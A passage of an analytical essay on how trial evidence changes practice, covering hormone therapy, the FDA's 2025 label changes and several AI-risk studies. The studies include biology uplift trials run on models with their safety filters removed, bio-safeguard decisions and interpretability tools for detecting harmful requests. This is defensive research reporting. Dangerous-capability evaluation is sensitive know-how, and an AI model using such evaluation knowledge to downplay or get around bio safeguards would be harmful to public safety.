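Whether a trial finds harm does not predict very well how quickly a practice ends. Prescriptions for doxazosin fell by less than a quarter, although the trial found that it led to substantially more heart and circulation problems than the comparison drug. Doctors also prescribe doxazosin for enlarged prostates, so this figure understates how many stopped using it for blood pressure. Transplants ended quickly, although their trials found only that they worked no better than the alternative. Because transplants had severe side effects, they were clearly the worse choice without an added benefit. Stents and beta-blockers are much easier on patients, so a doctor who doubts their benefit has less reason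 to stop using them quickly.

*Failure to adopt beneficial therapies caused by bias in medical evidence evaluation* (Aberegg, Arkes and Terry, 2006) reports an experiment that provides more direct evidence about how doctors react to harm. The researchers sent descriptions of imaginary trials to specialists in lung disease and critical care. Each description had two versions, one in which the treatment helped patients and one in which it harmed them. Each doctor saw one version, chosen at random, and said whether the result would change how they treated patients.

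| Imaginary trial | Doctors | Would change practice if treatment helped | Would change practice if treatment harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 174 | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Second | 138 | 37.1% | 95.3% |

Aberegg and colleagues call the difference a bias and suggest that it helps explain why doctors are slow to take up treatments that work. But it need not be a bias, because starting a treatment can bring costs and unknown side effects, while stopping one often brings neither, and a careful doctor could reasonably ask for stronger evidence before starting. Doctors who already doubted the treatment would also find a harmful result easier to believe. Fewer than half of the doctors invited took part, and they all reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do with real patients.

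The experiment also leaves out the most common situation in the cases above, where a trial finds that a treatment in use neither helps nor harms. Howard and Shen worry that doctors adopt treatments after good results but don't abandon them after disappointing ones. This and what Aberegg and colleagues found could both be true if doctors respond strongly to harm, less strongly to benefit, and least to a result of no difference.

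If doctors respond most strongly to harm, that would help explain why the hormone trial had such a large effect. A trial that found no effect on heart disease, and no extra breast cancers or strokes, might have led to a decline more like the one for stents. Niven and colleagues reviewed 109 publications on abandoning medical practices and found that 73 percent gave harm as a reason to stop and 63 percent gave lack of benefit. Those figures show what the writers considered good reasons, not how quickly doctors acted on them.

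### Money, substitutes and the number of trials

Payment explains even less of the difference in speed than harm does. Transplants were expensive and profitable, yet they disappeared within a few years. Episiotomy brought doctors no extra income and lasted for decades. Stent use fell more in places where doctors earned more for each procedure. Payment could still have slowed that decline, because hospitals and countries differ in many other ways, but it was clearly not the main reason some practices ended faster than others.

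The availability of a substitute does not seem to explain why some practices ended quickly and others did not, although a good substitute should make a practice easier to stop. Women with breast cancer could have standard chemotherapy instead of a transplant, and patients with angina could take medicine instead of having a stent. The alternative to episiotomy was not to cut, which required no replacement treatment. Trials usually compare a treatment with its main alternative, so most treatments that fail a trial have a substitute ready.

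The number of trials does not correspond to how quickly a practice ended either. CAST and COURAGE were both single trials. Several trials had found no benefit from routine episiotomy, and four had raised concerns about anemia drugs. Whether the results arrive together may matter more. The results of the transplant trials came out within weeks of one another and nearly all agreed, so supporters had little evidence to cite except one trial from South Africa. The trials of anemia drugs were spread over 11 years, and the results of the beta-blocker trials conflicted at first.

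### Whether patients could refuse

Practices declined fastest where patients had time to learn of the trial results and refuse treatment. A woman considering a transplant faced weeks of gruelling treatment and was likely to ask whether it worked. Women on hormones took a pill every day and could stop without asking anyone. Patients had much less say over the practices that declined slowly. Obstetricians decided on an episiotomy during the birth, and cardiologists could insert a stent during a test the patient had already agreed to.

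This explanation fits the cases better than the others, but there are few cases, and researchers chose to study them partly because they were striking. Doxazosin and beta-blockers are also pills that patients could refuse, yet use of both declined fairly little. Perhaps patients never heard about those trials, or heard nothing that frightened them. The gradual decline of transplants within each hospital could also have happened because referring doctors changed their advice without any pressure from patients.

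If patients often decide how fast a practice ends, the speed of its decline is poor evidence of what doctors believed. The strength of the earlier evidence is a poor guide to speed too. Transplants and episiotomy both had weak support, but transplants almost vanished in four years while episiotomy lingered for decades. Only 16 publications in Niven and colleagues' review explained why doctors had first adopted a practice, and 10 of them cited observational research. Hormone therapy had far more observational support than transplants did, and it still fell quickly. Beta-blockers had support from randomized trials and have so far declined little, if at all. Doctors who weigh evidence would be expected to keep using them, but so would doctors acting out of habit.

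## What later follow-up and regulators made of the 2002 verdict

The Women's Health Initiative stopped giving women hormones in 2002 and 2004, but its researchers kept following them for more than 20 years, so they could check which harms and benefits lasted and whether hormones had changed the death rate. Hormone use fell for most of that time, but doctors began to prescribe more in the early 2020s. In November 2025 the FDA moved to drop most of the warnings it had added after the 2002 trial.

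### Deaths and heart disease

Manson, Aragaki and colleagues (2017), in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Long-term All-Cause and Cause-Specific Mortality*, counted deaths among all 27,347 women in the two hormone trials. After 18 years, 27.1 percent of the women assigned to hormones had died, compared with 27.6 percent of those assigned to placebo. The hazard ratio for death was 1.02 for the combined pill and 0.94 for estrogen alone, and chance could explain both differences from placebo. Women had taken the pills for a median of 5.6 years in one trial and 7.2 in the other, so the result provides little evidence about taking hormones for decades.

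During treatment, women in their fifties on hormones died about 30 percent less often than those on placebo (hazard ratio 0.69, interval 0.51 to 0.94), while women in their seventies on hormones died slightly more often. Manson and colleagues compared the two age groups by dividing the younger group's hazard ratio by the older group's. The result was 0.61 during treatment but 0.87 over the full 18 years, with an interval that reached 1.00. The younger women's early advantage may have been partly luck. It may also have been real but ended when they stopped taking hormones. In that case, the 18-year result would be weaker because about six in seven of the deaths came after treatment stopped.

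*Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Health Outcomes During the Intervention and Extended Poststopping Phases* (Manson, Chlebowski and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest account of the heart disease results. By the final count for the treatment period, 196 women on the combined pill and 159 on placebo had developed heart disease. The hazard ratio was 1.18 (confidence interval 0.95 to 1.45), compared with 1.29 in the first report. In the trial of estrogen alone, the count was 204 on estrogen and 222 on placebo. The evidence that the combined pill harms the heart had become weaker, but the protection doctors had expected in the 1990s still did not appear.

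The same paper reported the global index, the trial's count of serious illnesses and deaths, by age. The results varied considerably with both age and type of treatment. Among women in their fifties, the combined pill led to slightly more such events, 12 a year per 10,000 women, while estrogen alone led to 19 fewer. Among women in their seventies, the combined pill led to 38 more and estrogen alone to 51 more.

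### Breast cancer after 20 years

In 2020 Rowan Chlebowski and colleagues reported on breast cancer after more than 20 years of follow-up. The counts in the table appear in summaries by Physician's Weekly, NEJM Journal Watch and MDedge.

| Treatment and outcome | Hormones | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined pill: breast cancers | 584 | 447 | 1.28 (1.13–1.45) |
| Combined pill: deaths from breast cancer | 71 | 53 | 1.35 (0.94–1.95) |
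| Estrogen alone: breast cancers | 238 | 296 | 0.78 (0.65–0.93) |
| Estrogen alone: deaths from breast cancer | 30 | 46 | 0.60 (0.37–0.97) |

Over the whole period, about 13 more women in every 1,000 developed breast cancer on the combined pill than on placebo, and about 10 fewer in every 1,000 on estrogen alone. In 2002 the confidence interval for breast cancer on the combined pill began at 1.00, which left room for doubt. With three times as many cases, the estimate has hardly changed and the interval is now well above 1. It is still uncertain whether the extra cancers led to extra deaths, since the difference is about one death a year per 10,000 women.

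The result for estrogen alone conflicts with observational studies, which the Collaborative Group on Hormonal Factors in Breast Cancer pooled from around the world. *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* (2025) summarizes the group's figures. Compared with women who had never used hormones, women who had been taking estrogen alone for 5 to 14 years had 1.33 times the risk of breast cancer, and those who had been taking combined therapy for that long had 2.08 times the risk. Vaginal estrogen was the only type not associated with an increased risk.

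*Type and timing of menopausal hormone therapy and breast cancer risk* (2019) discusses why estrogen was linked to less breast cancer in the trials but not in observational studies. Estrogen may act differently when women start it long after menopause, as most women in the trials did. The reduction may also have arisen mainly by chance, since drugs that block estrogen are known to prevent breast cancer, or estrogen may have made tumours harder to see on a mammogram. In the Women's Health Initiative, 85 percent of the women who developed breast cancer in the estrogen trial were overweight or obese, so its result may not hold for thinner women. A weakness of the observational studies is that women who take hormones see doctors more often and have more mammograms, so more of their cancers are found.

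Longer follow-up also found effects on less common cancers. According to *Updates in Hormone Replacement Therapy for Survivors of Gynecologic Cancers*, the combined pill reduced cancer of the uterine lining, while estrogen alone increased both ovarian cancer and deaths from it. *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer* reports no clear overall effect after nearly 24 years, but 10 liver cancers among women who had started the combined pill in their fifties, compared with none on placebo. Few people would conclude from this that the pill is especially dangerous for younger women, and the lower death rate in the same age group calls for some of the same caution.

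### The fall in breast cancer after 2002

If combined therapy causes breast cancer, there should have been fewer cases once millions of women stopped taking it. Ravdin, Cronin and colleagues (2007) used American cancer registries to look for this drop in *The Decrease in Breast-Cancer Incidence in 2003 in the United States*. They compared 2001 with 2004, leaving out the years between, when rates were changing. The age-adjusted rate had fallen by 8.6 percent, or about 17,000 of the roughly 200,000 invasive breast cancers that American doctors were diagnosing each year. The rate fell only in women aged 50 and over, and it fell more for tumours that grow in response to estrogen.

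The timing of the fall in breast cancer and the type of tumour affected both suggest that hormones were the cause, but the size of the fall is harder to explain. In the health plans described earlier, 14.6 percent of women were taking combined therapy before July 2002. If that share fell by 65 percent, as in the household survey, about 5 percent were still taking it afterwards. If the extra risk also disappears as soon as a woman stops, the trial's first hazard ratio of 1.26 implies that breast cancer should have fallen by only 2.4 percent. The ratio of 1.49, which counts only women who kept taking their pills, implies a fall of 4.3 percent. The Collaborative Group's figure of 2.08 for long-term users implies 8.9 percent, close to the actual fall. So either long-term users had a much higher risk than women in the trial, which is plausible because many had taken hormones for longer, or something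 else also reduced the number of diagnoses.

Mammography is the main alternative explanation for the fall in diagnoses. A woman who no longer needs a hormone prescription may see her doctor less often and miss a mammogram, which would delay the diagnosis of any cancer she has. Jemal, Ward and Thun (2007) found in *Recent trends in breast cancer incidence rates by age and tumor characteristics* that the rate of small tumours had been falling since 1999. They suggested that screening had already caught most of the cancers it could find early, but thought the sharp drop from 2002 to 2003 might reflect the decline in hormone use.

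The speed of the fall is also hard to explain, because it began in mid-2002 and was levelling off a year later, whereas a breast cancer usually takes years to grow large enough to detect. Preventing new tumours could not have reduced diagnoses that quickly, but stopping hormones might have slowed or shrunk small existing ones. The trial offers some support for this. In *Breast Cancer after Use of Estrogen plus Progestin in Postmenopausal Women*, Chlebowski, Kuller and colleagues (2009) reported that the extra risk declined markedly within about two years of stopping, and that differences in mammography did not account for the change. Stopping hormones therefore probably caused a substantial part of the national fall, but nobody can say with confidence how many of the 17,000 cases it accounts for, or how many of those cancers were delayed rather than prevented.

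### How many women died from avoiding estrogen

Sarrel, Njike and colleagues (2013) made the best-known estimate of the harm done by the abandonment, in *The Mortality Toll of Estrogen Avoidance*. They concluded that between 18,601 and 91,610 American women had died early over ten years because they did not take estrogen. The estimate covers women in their fifties who had had a hysterectomy, and in outline it multiplies three numbers:

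deaths a year = extra death rate without estrogen × number of such women × fall in the share taking estrogen.

The first number came from the estrogen trial, where women in their fifties on placebo had about 13 more deaths a year per 10,000 than those on estrogen. As an illustration, suppose there were 6 million such women and the share taking estrogen fell by 50 percentage points. Then 3 million more women would have gone without it, and at 13 per 10,000 there would have been 3,900 additional deaths a year, or 39,000 in a decade.

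The estimated toll depends on the figure of 13 per 10,000, which comes from one age group of about 3,300 women in a trial whose overall effect on deaths was not clearly different from zero. The toll would be smaller to the extent that the difference in the trial was due to chance, and zero if all of it was. Applying the figure to the country also assumes that women who avoided estrogen would have benefited as much as the trial's volunteers did.

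The figure also leaves out older women who avoided a stroke by stopping, and women of all ages who avoided breast cancer by giving up the combined pill. It therefore doesn't measure the net effect of all the women stopping treatment, although people sometimes quote it as if it did. The calculation makes a fair case that women in their fifties without a uterus had the least reason to stop, but it is much weaker as a count of deaths.

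### Prescribing falls, then rises

Hormone use kept falling long after 2002. In Yang and Toriola's household survey, 4.7 percent of postmenopausal women were taking hormones by 2020, down from 26.9 percent in 1999. Gotkine and Sohrabi (2026), in *2007 to 2023 Saw Decline in Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use*, report that use fell between 2007 and 2023 among women in their late forties, early fifties and late fifties, and remained low.

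The clearest record of the recovery in hormone prescribing comes from the Johns Hopkins Health System in Maryland. *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends in menopause* (Sarnak, 2026) describes an analysis of 103,488 women aged 40 to 69 who visited the system's gynecology and obstetrics clinics between 2016 and early 2026. Until the end of 2024, doctors there wrote between 18 and 28 hormone orders per 1,000 patients each quarter. The rate rose from 35 to 50 during 2025 and reached 61 in the first quarter of 2026. It rose most sharply among women aged 45 to 59.

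Prescribing had begun to rise around 2022 and rose faster from about January 2024, well before the FDA announced new labels in November 2025. The announcement may still have added to the increase, because the rate rose by 11 in the first quarter of 2026, after average rises of 5 a quarter during 2025. These are orders at one health system, and a woman who takes estrogen and a progestogen separately may account for two, so the figure of 61 per 1,000 can't be compared with the national survey's 4.7 percent. The growth was in vaginal estrogen, patches and progestogens, so women were not simply returning to the pill that the trial had tested.

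### The case for removing the warnings

In July 2025 the FDA held an expert panel on hormone therapy. On November 10 its parent department, the US Department of Health and Human Services, announced that the agency would ask companies to remove the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia. The boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining in women who take estrogen alone would stay. The new labels would also advise starting hormones before age 60 or within ten years of menopause. *Hormone Therapy in Menopause* (White, 2026) reports that the change also dropped the 2003 advice to use the lowest dose for the shortest time.

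The department mainly argued that the warnings had frightened the wrong women. Most participants in the 2002 trial were well past menopause, but the warning reached every woman with hot flashes who picked up a prescription. The argument is strongest for vaginal estrogen, which carried the same warning as the pills. Very little of it enters the blood, the trials never tested it, and the pooled observational studies did not link it to breast cancer. The argument is also reasonable for younger women with symptoms, whose absolute risks are small.

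Other parts of the announcement do not match the record. HHS described the trial's increase in breast cancer as statistically non-significant, which was arguable in 2002 but not after the longer follow-up. Use had already fallen steeply before the first boxed warning in January 2003, but HHS dated the collapse to the warnings. The department said the trial had used a formulation no longer in common use, yet the announcement also welcomed a generic version of Premarin, the estrogen in both trials, and called it "widely used".

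The claims about prevention are more serious, because they revive the reason doctors prescribed hormones to healthy women in the 1990s. HHS said that women who start early may cut their risk of heart and circulatory disease by as much as 50 percent and of Alzheimer's disease by 35 percent. One randomized trial found a heart benefit of about that size. Schierbeck, Rejnmark and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of hormone replacement therapy on cardiovascular events in recently postmenopausal women*, followed 1,006 Danish women for ten years, and 16 of those on hormones died or had a heart attack or heart failure, compared with 33 of those not on them. But the women knew which group they were in, and 49 events are too few to be conclusive. The Women's Health Initiative, which included far more women, had favourable results among women in their fifties for estrogen alone but not for the combined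 pill. No large trial has shown that hormones prevent dementia, and the combined pill roughly doubled the risk of it among women aged 65 and over.

### Objections to the process

Critics objected to both the FDA's decision and how the agency reached it. The FDA normally takes disputed questions to an advisory committee, a standing group of outside experts who question the evidence in public under conflict-of-interest rules. Perrone reported in 2025 that the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, had instead invited a dozen doctors and researchers who overwhelmingly favoured hormone therapy, many of whom prescribed the drugs or advised their manufacturers. The panel's views are therefore weak evidence of what experts in general think.

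The FDA made the change product by product, approving new labels for six products in February 2026 and for three estrogen patches on October 30, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). The agency again did not convene an advisory committee, and officials said they could provide the supporting evidence later. Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, warned that sweeping changes could make real harms less visible, especially to women who have had hormone-sensitive cancers.

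The new labels still mention the risks of heart disease and breast cancer, but outside the boxed warning, where many patients and busy doctors will not look. The change was intended to make these risks less prominent, and critics object to it for that reason.

### New studies in the autumn of 2026

Several studies of hormones and the heart appeared after the FDA's announcement. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Start menopause hormone therapy early for a lower heart disease risk*, describes one in JAMA Internal Medicine that used 20 years of data. In that study, women who started hormones shortly before or after menopause had a 22 percent lower risk of cardiovascular disease than women who took none.

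A larger study in November was less encouraging about prevention. Researchers presented it at the American Heart Association's annual meeting, according to Swain's *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk* (2026). They followed 52,330 women aged 45 to 59, half of them on hormones, for an average of 12 years. Emarat Al Youm's *العلاج الهرموني للنساء قبل الـ 60 لا يضر بالقلب* (2026) reports that 4.4 percent of the women on hormones and 4.6 percent of the others had a heart attack, stroke or other heart disease. These percentages imply about 1,150 and 1,200 women, and a risk ratio of 0.96 with a confidence interval of roughly 0.88 to 1.04.

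Both studies are observational, and the results of observational studies still disagree with those of trials. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* (2020) pooled the two kinds of study separately.

| Outcome | Randomized trials | Observational studies |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 1.00 (0.96–1.04) | 0.90 (0.79–1.02) |
| Heart attack | 1.04 (0.94–1.14) | 0.79 (0.75–0.84) |
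| Stroke | 1.14 (1.04–1.25) | 0.98 (0.85–1.13) |
| Blood clots in the veins | 1.70 (1.33–2.16) | 1.32 (1.13–1.54) |

For heart attacks, the observational figure is 0.76 times the trial figure, and the Women's Health Initiative's own comparison for estrogen alone gave a factor of 0.77. If this gap is mostly bias, an observational study of a treatment that did nothing for the heart would show a reduction of about 23 percent, almost exactly what the September study found. Some of the gap may instead arise because women in observational studies were younger, and newer studies may make users and non-users more comparable.

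The November study is reassuring about large harms but cannot rule out smaller ones. Correcting for a bias as large as the old one would raise its estimate from 0.96 to about 1.26, a moderate increase in risk. The study also fits badly with the department's claim about prevention. If hormones halved the risk at these ages, about 2.3 percent of the women taking them should have become ill, rather than the 4.4 percent who did, and the usual bias would have made the benefit look even larger.

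Clots remain a concern, at least with pills. Colangelo (2026) reported on another study that September in *Estrogen tablets could increase risk of blood clots*. Many doctors now prefer patches, which deliver estrogen through the skin so that it doesn't pass through the liver first. This preference is sensible, but it rests on observational comparisons and reasoning about how the drug works, as did the earlier belief about heart disease.

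### What moved opinion this time

In October 2026 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists issued its first new guidance on menopausal symptoms since 2014. It recommends hormones for women with symptoms unless they have a particular reason to avoid them, such as a past blood clot, stroke or heart attack. Catherine Cansino, who helped write the guidance, called the treatment's safety "well-established" in NPR's *Hot flashes, night sweats, insomnia* (2026), but complained that exaggerated claims led some people to take risks they should not. JoAnn Manson, who led the long-term analyses of deaths, told the Associated Press that hormones should be the first treatment for moderate to severe symptoms, in a report that ABC News republished as *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (2026).

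Researchers who produced the evidence of harm thus agree with the specialists who prescribe the drugs about treating symptoms, and the trials support them. At the rate for women in their fifties, five years on the combined pill would cause about 6 extra serious illnesses or deaths per 1,000 women. A woman whose hot flashes keep her awake every night could reasonably accept that risk. Prescribing does not look excessive by this standard either, since about one woman in five has severe hot flashes, many more than the Johns Hopkins orders could cover.

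But the evidence does not explain why opinion changed when it did. The results by age were available in 2013 and the figures on deaths in 2017, but use kept falling. It began to recover around 2022 without any new trial of comparable size. Sarnak and her colleague Wen Shen attribute the rise to wider recognition of women's health, coverage in traditional and social media, and patients who asked for treatment. Doctors may have needed years to absorb the later results, or may have feared blame for ignoring a boxed warning. Many may also have been waiting for other doctors to move first. A slow rise that starts without important news is roughly what one would expect if people were learning from one another, and the long decline may have lasted for the same reason.

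The return to treating symptoms corrects an overreaction, though the evidence would have justified it about ten years earlier. The evidence for returning to prevention is much weaker. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against using hormones to prevent chronic disease after menopause, and no large trial since then has justified changing that recommendation. Enthusiasm for preventive use has nevertheless spread beyond the United States. The Israeli journalist Manhardt (2026), in *Menopause hormone therapy is being sold as an anti-aging miracle*, recalls telling a gynecologist that she had no troublesome symptoms. He urged her to take hormones anyway, to prevent heart attacks, dementia, belly fat and wrinkles. Among women in their fifties who still had a uterus, the combined pill in the trial caused 12 extra serious illnesses or deaths per 10,000 women each year. A woman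 in that group who has no hot flashes would get little benefit in exchange for that risk.

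## Experiments that tested beliefs about AI risk

Nobody can tell from everyday experience whether AI models make biological attacks more likely, just as doctors in the 1990s could not tell from their own patients whether hormones prevented heart attacks. Researchers therefore relied at first on tests that are quick to run, such as written questions about virology. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a model that answers such questions well may still not enable an untrained person to do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, researchers measured "uplift", the improvement a person gets from access to a model, in a large randomized trial.

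### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks in up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Together, the tasks simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so refusals were less likely to obscure their abilities. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

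The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, also gives the rates for each task.

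| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The trial had too few successes to detect anything but a very large effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. With the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

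The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86 percent probability of at least some benefit. People with models also grew cells about six days sooner. The researchers had divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and more people with models than without reached 21 of those steps. These 21 results are weaker evidence than they appear because they are far from independent. The same people attempted all the steps, and nobody could reach a late step without passing the earlier ones.

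Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while participants with them became less convinced that they had helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### A fourfold gain at the computer

Another study from the same month seemed to give the opposite answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores available, novices with models did better than the experts.

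The studies used models from the same period, so better AI cannot explain much of the gap, but the tasks were very different. A novice at a computer can score a point by copying a correct answer from a model, while a novice in a laboratory must also recognize which advice is wrong and carry out the rest by hand, and one mistake can ruin days of work. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so novices failed to use some of the models' ability even when no physical work was involved.

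The computer study also had a looser design. Ten of its participants, who had no science background, alternated between working with and without models, while the other 47 mostly did a single task each. A ratio can also look large when success rates are low. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study, puts accuracy at 5 percent without models and 17 percent with them, so if those figures are right, novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong.

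Scores on such problems are a surrogate outcome for laboratory ability, much as irregular heartbeats were for death in CAST. Experts surveyed in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* said they would raise their estimates of the risk if models gained certain abilities, such as matching top virologists on a written test. Unlike the heart drugs in CAST, AI models probably helped a little with the real outcome too, so the error here would be to assume that a fourfold gain on a test means an equally large gain in the laboratory.

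The laboratory tasks are also a surrogate for the outcome that matters, which is an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. A real attacker would have none of this help, but might also have more than eight weeks and a stronger motive than hourly pay.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a comparison of the two studies, concluded that AI is lowering knowledge barriers faster than physical ones. Later work weakened that conclusion. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. They looked at a planning step in the DNA task that participants could do entirely on a computer. The trial's records suggested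 that 56 people in the AI group had made the right choice at this step. Only 12 of them completed the task, which pointed to a lack of manual skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could work.

If 12 of 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent implied by the original count. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so 41 percent is probably too high for novices in general. Still, bad advice from the models seems to have caused many of the failures that people had attributed to poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. If so, a new trial could find more uplift even if novices' manual skill has not improved.

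### Whether the trial changed beliefs

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12 percent success with the internet alone and 27 percent with AI. Superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 percent, while virologists predicted 30 and 40 percent. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

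The trial was very strong evidence that forecasters had underestimated how hard the work was. If novices with AI had a 27 percent chance of finishing, as the median forecast held, a result as low as 4 out of 77 would occur about once in a million trials. The forecasters' two medians also imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial was only weak evidence against that. The result for the core tasks is about 3.4 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it has that effect, when each hypothesis is given the underlying success rate that fits it best. This is weaker evidence than two of the doctors' opinions in the earlier cascade illustration.

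Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters, now knowing the results, again estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

A modest change was reasonable. The question covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and a trial of novices has little bearing on either. It also concerned 2028, when models will be much better than in mid-2025. If a forecaster attributed a third of the risk to novices using AI, and halved that part after seeing the trial, the total would fall only from 0.3 to 0.25 percent.

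The forecasts also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues describe as growing consensus. But respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results before they answered the second time. Some may have moved towards the group because they had seen its forecasts, as the doctors who rated drugs online did. The survey results don't show how much of the change came from the trial and how much from seeing other forecasts.

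Outside the survey, many people interpreted the trial to fit what they already believed. Rodriguez and colleagues recall that some commentators took it as proof that biology depends on skills learned through hands-on practice, while others said only that the models of mid-2025 had not been good enough. Both readings fit the main result. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR that several people had somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk. Righetti also valued the trial for settling a dispute among experts about how well novices do without AI.

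The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, helped to pay for the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Its members had an interest in a reassuring result like this one, which might lead them to relax their precautions. The blinded judging and the plans registered in advance make it unlikely that this interest shaped the result.

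Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, partly because its own trials had found that the model helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the company treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons. It does not treat the model as having "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to new weapons, because the model still has weaknesses that limit its ability to replace scarce experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biology safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier model.

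This classification does not contradict the trial, which tested much older models. It is also a decision about precautions, and a company can reasonably act on weaker evidence of danger than a scientist would need to announce a discovery. The planners of the Women's Health Initiative took a similar view when they required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. By September 2026 the argument was no longer about novices. According to MCNAIR's outside review of the decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, another model from that month, Anthropic's assessment focused on whether models can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work, which a trial of undergraduates cannot determine.

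### A research tool that lost a comparison

In another case, researchers changed their plans because of their own experiment. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders. These tools break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each meant to match an idea a person can recognize. Many researchers expected the features to help them find dangerous intentions or knowledge hidden in a model.

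In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful user requests, including kinds absent from the detector's training data. They reported that a linear probe, a much simpler method that learns to classify requests directly from the model's internal activity, did better. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed about half the gap. In March 2025 the team announced that it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

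More than one experiment contributed to this. A month earlier, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had compared the same kinds of method on more than 100 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders. The DeepMind team had also built and published such tools itself, so it was not just abandoning a trend it had followed.

Other researchers did not leave the field. Within days, Anthropic published a long study that used closely related tools to trace how one of its models reaches its answers. Google DeepMind itself released Gemma Scope 2, a large new collection of sparse autoencoders, in December 2025. The negative result concerned detection, where researchers know in advance what they are looking for and a simpler substitute exists. It had much less bearing on exploring a model to find things nobody thought to look for. Researchers seem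 to have noticed the difference, as specialists did when they kept using flecainide for patients whom CAST had not studied. But Anthropic was committed to its own tools and might have continued regardless of the evidence.

### Programmers who felt faster

The third case bears on how soon AI could speed up its own development, which many people consider central to the risk. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR studied 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

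The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They were better placed to judge the effect than doctors prescribing hormones to protect the heart, because they could watch the work as it happened, yet they didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. Personal experience is evidently a poor guide when people never see how long the same task would have taken with the other method.

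Despite wide publicity, the trial did not discourage programmers from using AI. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and found that more and more programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Others withheld the tasks they most wanted AI to help with. When METR described the problem in February 2026, its estimates had moved towards a benefit. Programmers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new recruits took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thought the true benefit was larger, because the missing people and tasks were probably those that AI helped most.

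Here the old result became weaker evidence mainly because the tools improved, and the researchers could no longer repeat the experiment properly because people had become attached to the tools. The Women's Health Initiative had a milder version of this problem when some of its placebo group began taking hormones.

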